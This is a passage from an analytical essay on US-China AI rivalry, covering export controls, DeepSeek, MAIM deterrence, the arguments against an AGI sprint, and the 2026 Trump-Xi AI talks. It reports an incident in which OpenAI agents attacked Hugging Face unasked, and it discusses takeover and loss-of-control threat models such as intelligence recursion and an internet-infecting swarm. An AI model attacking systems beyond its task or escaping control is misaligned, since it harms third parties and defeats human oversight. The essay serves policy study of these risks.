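This is strong evidence of state-backed competition, but the committees do not describe a Chinese race to AGI. Their foreword says that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses "stolen intelligence to close the gap", by training its models on the outputs of American ones. They say Beijing wants market share and lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The House Select Committee on China's press release announcing the findings, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China in its headline of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The investigation looked mainly at why American companies adopt Chinese models, so it was not designed to find an AGI programme. Even so, both committees had a strong incentive to publicise such a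 programme, and they emphasised market share and dependence instead.

The committees and Graylin disagree about how far the state directs the release of open-weight models. The committees call it a deliberate national strategy, and note that China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Graylin thinks the strategy emerged from commercial competition, with Alibaba releasing its models to attract cloud customers and DeepSeek releasing its own to attract researchers. Both could be right, since a government can adopt a strategy that began with its companies. Graylin also accepts that the state can direct these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

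China also wants control of the whole AI supply chain, the subject of chapter 8 of the USCC's 2026 report, "Silicon to Sovereignty". Xi Jinping called for China to master core AI technologies at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Such control would be as useful to a country that feared losing access to foreign chips as to one planning to build AGI.

A Chinese AGI effort might also look different from an American one. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, China's work on robots could be a route to AGI that Americans watching for giant data centres would miss. The USCC's *Two Loops* suggests that data from Chinese factories and robots could give China advantages even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks.

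China could also be working on AGI in secret, and the House committees' report, like the USCC's in 2024, has a classified annex. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. But a secret programme that relied on huge models would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, so a government running one would be unlikely to turn away H200s.

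### Changes in Beijing since the summer of 2026

Beijing's stance has shown signs of hardening. On 8 July, *China eyes AI model curbs as tech rivalry moves beyond chips* (Wang, 2026) reported that China was considering restrictions on AI models. Two weeks later, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) described possible controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. The House committees wrote in November that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so the idea was apparently still under consideration.

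Such controls would weaken one of the arguments that China is not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, denied that a race to AGI was under way. In October 2026, they and Rendall still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A government that stopped its companies from publishing their best models would be moving toward that kind of secrecy and control, and would give up some of the influence that open models have brought it.

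These reports came soon after Washington briefly banned two of Anthropic's models, so Beijing may have been copying the United States. But it could also have been worried about what hackers would do with models like Zhipu's, or have wanted Chinese companies to earn more from their work. The House committees note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. At the same time, the two governments were preparing for talks on AI.

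Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. That report and the Five-Year Plan's mention of AGI suggest that official indifference to AGI may be fading. They do not yet show that Beijing has decided to reach AGI first, or that American conduct caused the change.

### What export controls did to China

Export controls are the best chance to see whether American actions changed China's, because they began on a known date and were aimed at China. They could make it harder for China to race now, but also give it more reason to make sure it can race later.

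There is good evidence that export controls slowed China down. Graylin, a critic of the controls, accepts that restrictions on chipmaking tools limited Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC in the near term. Chinese alternatives are still one to two generations behind the most advanced Western products.

The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule may not cut off access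 completely. Smuggling also weakens the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) claims that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, although Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

Without the chip controls, the gap between American and Chinese models might have shrunk faster or closed, so its shrinking doesn't show that the controls failed. Some of China's progress may also have come from copying American models, which the controls do little to prevent. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of it, since researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers.

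There is also evidence that the controls spurred self-reliance. Graylin says they "clearly accelerated" the development of Chinese alternatives and forced companies such as DeepSeek to make their models more efficient. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been adapting models to Chinese chips, and developers have already trained some models on those chips. The government has recently pushed leading laboratories to make their models work well on local chips before release.

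But China's ambitions for self-reliance and AI long predate the sweeping US chip controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have created them. The "Made in China 2025" industrial plan dates from 2015. The State Council's AI plan came out in 2017, five years before the controls, and helped to set off American fears of a race, so at that point the United States was reacting to China.

The export controls could still have changed how fast China pursued those ambitions, and who helped. A Chinese laboratory that can freely buy Nvidia chips has little commercial reason to use inferior local ones, even if the government wants it to. Once the controls restricted those purchases, the laboratories became willing customers for Chinese chipmakers. This explanation fits the evidence, but we can't observe what China would have done without the controls. Batteries and electric cars would be a useful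 comparison, because China built dominant industries in both without an American embargo. If its chip industry grew no faster after 2022 than those industries did at a similar stage, the controls would explain less of its growth.

The case that the United States changed China's behavior is therefore fairly good for chips but weak for AGI. The export controls probably hastened a Chinese effort to do without American hardware. No public evidence shows that they persuaded Beijing to pursue AGI, and Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s suggests it decided instead to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

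### How each side read DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 gave the US and Chinese governments the same event to interpret. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines what people said about DeepSeek in the following months. It compares US government texts with articles from Xinhuanet, a Chinese state news site, and discussions on Reddit with those on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform. It looks at how each group connected physical things, such as chips, data centres and model weights, to political stories about sovereignty, scale and openness.

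The groups drew different conclusions from DeepSeek's use of Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under the export controls. American officials concluded that the controls leaked. Xinhuanet argued that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. Zhihu users celebrated DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

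Liu and Widder propose that claims about a race work in a loop. Officials use them to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite the results as proof of the race, which justifies more of the same. For example, the chip controls led Nvidia to make a weaker product, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and American officials took this as a reason for tighter controls. Data centres follow a similar loop. The belief that progress requires ever more computing power attracts the money to build them, and their existence then seems to confirm the belief. R1 could have broken this loop, because it performed well with a small fraction of the computing power its American rivals were thought to need. But neither government gave up on scale, and American officials argued that efficient Chinese models were a reason to build faster.

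This is close to what Merton described. The study shows that such reasoning occurred, and that officials in each country could fit a surprising event into the story they already told. It is weaker evidence about why governments acted, because official texts, like the record of lobbying in Washington, cannot show that the race claim changed a decision. Xinhuanet publishes what the Chinese state wants people to read, which may differ from what its leaders tell each other. Reddit and Zhihu users are not representative of either public, and few of them make policy.

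To show that the loop caused a decision, researchers would need evidence from before the decision, such as internal memos, draft budgets or testimony from the people involved. They would also need to show that officials would have decided differently without the talk of a race. Little of that evidence is available from Washington, and almost none from Beijing. The Chinese texts do show what state media concluded in public. Xinhuanet took DeepSeek's success as proof that China could withstand American restrictions, which is an argument for self-reliance and does not require believing in a race to AGI.

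## What an American sprint to AGI would provoke

So far, China seems to have responded to American pressure mainly by trying to do without American hardware. It would have much less time for that if the United States began an AGI sprint, a state-led crash programme to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival. Building a domestic chip industry that might catch up in ten years would not protect China if the United States might dominate the world within two years.

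*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would try to stop an American sprint to AGI. It objects that the USCC's proposed Manhattan Project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone).

### Why China would try to stop a sprint

An American sprint would threaten China whether it succeeded or failed. If the United States built superintelligence and kept control of it, the AI might find China's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave China unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. If the United States lost control of it, China would be in as much danger as everyone else. Either way, Chinese leaders would have a reason to act before the project was finished. The United States faced a milder version of this choice in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling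 China's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a sprint would be almost impossible to hide or protect. They imagine a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites would spot it and missiles could reach it. Putting it underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. The USCC never proposed a compound, though, and Kuiken expected AI companies to do the work under contract. A programme spread across their existing data centres would be harder to destroy or recognise as a sprint, but would give spies more places to look.

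A sprint could provoke China even if it achieved little. In one scenario Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the United States gets ahead, escapes sabotage and keeps control of its AI, but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

The sprint would also endanger the United States. It might well rely on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards would probably end in loss of control, but that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a risk of ten percent or more.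 By comparison, in the original Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely instead on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They describe a series of escalating responses that starts with spying on a rival's AI project, then moves to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Physical attacks on the same targets come next, followed by threats against assets unrelated to AI. They expect the milder responses to be enough in most cases.

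"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the United States and China, and needs no treaty. To keep it stable, the two governments would have to understand each other's escalation ladders, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site had followed the rules, so that neither side would have to reveal its secrets.

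In the two-player game, a sabotage risk above one quarter would remove the incentive to race alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, a state gets 5 by racing alone and 4 if both hold back, so it races. Suppose the other state sabotages a lone racer's project with probability *s*, leaving the racer with 1, the same as if both had raced. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 5(1 − *s*) + 1*s*, or 5 − 4*s*, which is less than 4 once *s* exceeds one quarter. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, and two states that trusted each other would both hold back.

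But if the prize for winning alone is 100 instead of 5, the chance of sabotage has to exceed about 97 percent to deter a sprint. Lowering a sabotaged racer's payoff to −100 would reduce that threshold to 48 percent, but a loss of that size would mean something close to war. MAIM is therefore least likely to deter a sprint when the prize is enormous, which is the situation its designers have in mind.

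Besides deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect the most capable models from theft, and encourage companies to prevent misuse. In practice, this would be hard to separate from the contest with China. The paper's example of smuggling involves chips that go legally to Singapore and then illegally to China.

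For the remaining part of its strategy, competitiveness, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the United States make its own AI chips in case of a crisis over Taiwan, adopt AI-enabled weapons and attract foreign AI scientists. The paper rejects a sprint for dominance but strongly supports competing. In January 2025, two months before it was published, co-author Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, ran an advertisement titled "America Must Win the AI War". The two positions are compatible if winning means having a stronger economy and better weapons, but a Chinese official who saw the headline could not have known that it meant this.

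### Turning the case for a sprint against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for a sprint should oppose one. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and care most about survival.

On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to stop it. The United States could avoid this danger only if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant or thought they could win the race themselves.

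The United States would also have trouble controlling what it built. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved too fast for anyone to catch up, which is also when control would be hardest. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also turn on its makers. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge would have more power than a democracy could easily check, and the public would have had no say in the hurried, secret project that gave them that power.

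The first of the three exceptions may partly apply today, since China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. But it would be unlikely to hold for long during an open American sprint, because announcing a Manhattan Project for AGI would show rivals how much the US government thinks AGI is worth.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", structured like the Stag Hunt. States prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to. This conclusion depends on leaders taking the dangers as seriously as Katzke and Futerman do. A president who thought China would back down and engineers would keep control of the AI could accept the assumptions about superintelligence and still prefer winning the race to mutual restraint.

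Restraint would also require verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks less likely than it did in 2024. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing ability to build its successors is now speeding up progress across the industry. The companies doing this work also sell AI to the public, so an inspector could not assume that the most dangerous research would happen at a separate site.

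In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning may bring smaller benefits than supporters of a race expect, and that the winner may not dominate its rivals. They add that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage is no special reason to race, because cooperation, or perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could also prevent that advantage.

Together, these arguments make a sprint hard to justify. If superintelligence would be decisive, China has a strong reason to attack the project, and if it wouldn't be, the winner gains too little to justify the risk. The second possibility is also a problem for MAIM, because a state that doubts superintelligence would be decisive has little reason to risk a conflict by sabotaging a rival's project.

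### Where MAIM could fail

A state can deter a rival's AI project only if it can detect it. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what it is training or whether researchers have found a better method. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, open-ended problems with no clear solution. They also note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps to conceal sabotage. A company could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

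They include setting escalation thresholds on the same list. A full intelligence recursion is an obvious candidate for a red line, but they distinguish it from research in which AI merely assists people, and companies could move gradually from assisted research to full recursion. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen". There is no public evidence that any government attacked an AI project in response. Perhaps no government thought the industry had crossed the line, or perhaps the sabotage was covert. A red line gives little warning if outsiders can't tell whether it has been crossed or enforced.

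The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, and its rival knows this. But sabotage has to come before a superintelligence is finished, because afterwards it may be too late. The state that is behind therefore has a reason to strike early, on poor evidence. The leader has a reason to hide its progress and deploy a new system before anyone can react, even without testing it properly.

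MAIM might even strengthen the belief that drives the race, which is that a country that alone has superintelligence could overpower all others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a country to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. China's leaders would need to find that comparison convincing to threaten sabotage in the way Hendrycks and colleagues expect, and there is little sign that they do. Promoting MAIM in Beijing would therefore mean promoting this belief. MAIM's supporters can reply that they are also spreading a second belief, that no country will be allowed to get superintelligence alone. But Chinese leaders might accept the first belief and doubt the second, which would give them a new reason to race.

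### The case for keeping a lead

Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, has made the strongest recent argument for an American lead. The speed of progress alarmed him, as did an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers. His plan begins with companies admitting outside evaluators, before any coordination among democracies or talks with China.

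Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?*, a critical reply by Bauschard (2026). If Chinese developers got ahead, he says, they would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If they came through safely, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

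This is a better argument than Kuiken's for the USCC's proposal, because it treats a lead as time that a country can spend on safety. A country well ahead of a less careful rival can stop to test its models without falling behind, which it couldn't do if the two were level. The argument holds even if China is only following closely and not racing to AGI.

But the American lead may be too short to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months. If he is right, most of the extra time would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China.

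Amodei wants to slow China down in AI and also to cooperate with it, but slowing it down makes cooperation harder. In his essay, he asks Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry took the essay as fresh evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits to needing China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.

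These remarks appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, so they are better evidence of how Beijing wants to portray American motives than of what it plans to do. Still, the ministry responded to a chief executive's blog post almost as if it were government policy. Two months later Washington restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres, one of the measures Amodei had asked for. Even if his post had no influence on the rule, Chinese officials could easily see the two as parts of one campaign.

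Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States should keep pace with China. He mainly objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI models becomes military domination. Drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as AI models, and a small lead may disappear when the next model comes out. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. That seems unfair, because the passage he quotes covers both possibilities.

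Amodei would have a stronger case if he relied on cyberattacks instead of drones. The cyber swarm he describes would need no factories, and Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American infrastructure in ways Americans could not detect or counter. Amodei would still need to show that the advantage would last and that a nuclear-armed country would submit to it.

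A very large American lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could. This is the security dilemma again, since a lead that makes Americans feel safe could convince Chinese leaders that they are running out of time.

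Other critics question the proposed slowdown itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that the US should aim to win the contest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing them all down. That is a good reason to let someone other than the companies set the pace, though it has little bearing on whether China would take advantage of a slowdown.

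### The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments did start talking about AI in 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued it for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

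*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, while the Chinese government's version of the agreement refers simply to AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name is therefore not evidence that either government was preparing for AI that far exceeds human experts.

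Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both militaries keep to this, it would ease Scharre's fear of a war that moves too fast for people to stop, but it would not limit how either country develops AGI.

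*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The American rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day. Analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). In November, China's limits on foreign access to its best models were still only a reported possibility. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met that month as planned.

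The incident channel could be useful after an accident. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese networks, officials in Beijing might mistake it for American sabotage, and a prompt explanation from Washington could keep them from retaliating. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had also discussed early warnings of AI threats before the September summit.

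A channel for discussing incidents does not let either government check what the other is training, and Katzke and Futerman consider such checks essential to avoiding a race. It also does not change what leaders think the winner would gain. Trump refused to back a slowdown in the same month as the Washington summit because he wanted to keep America ahead, and he evidently saw no conflict between that and talking to China about accidents.
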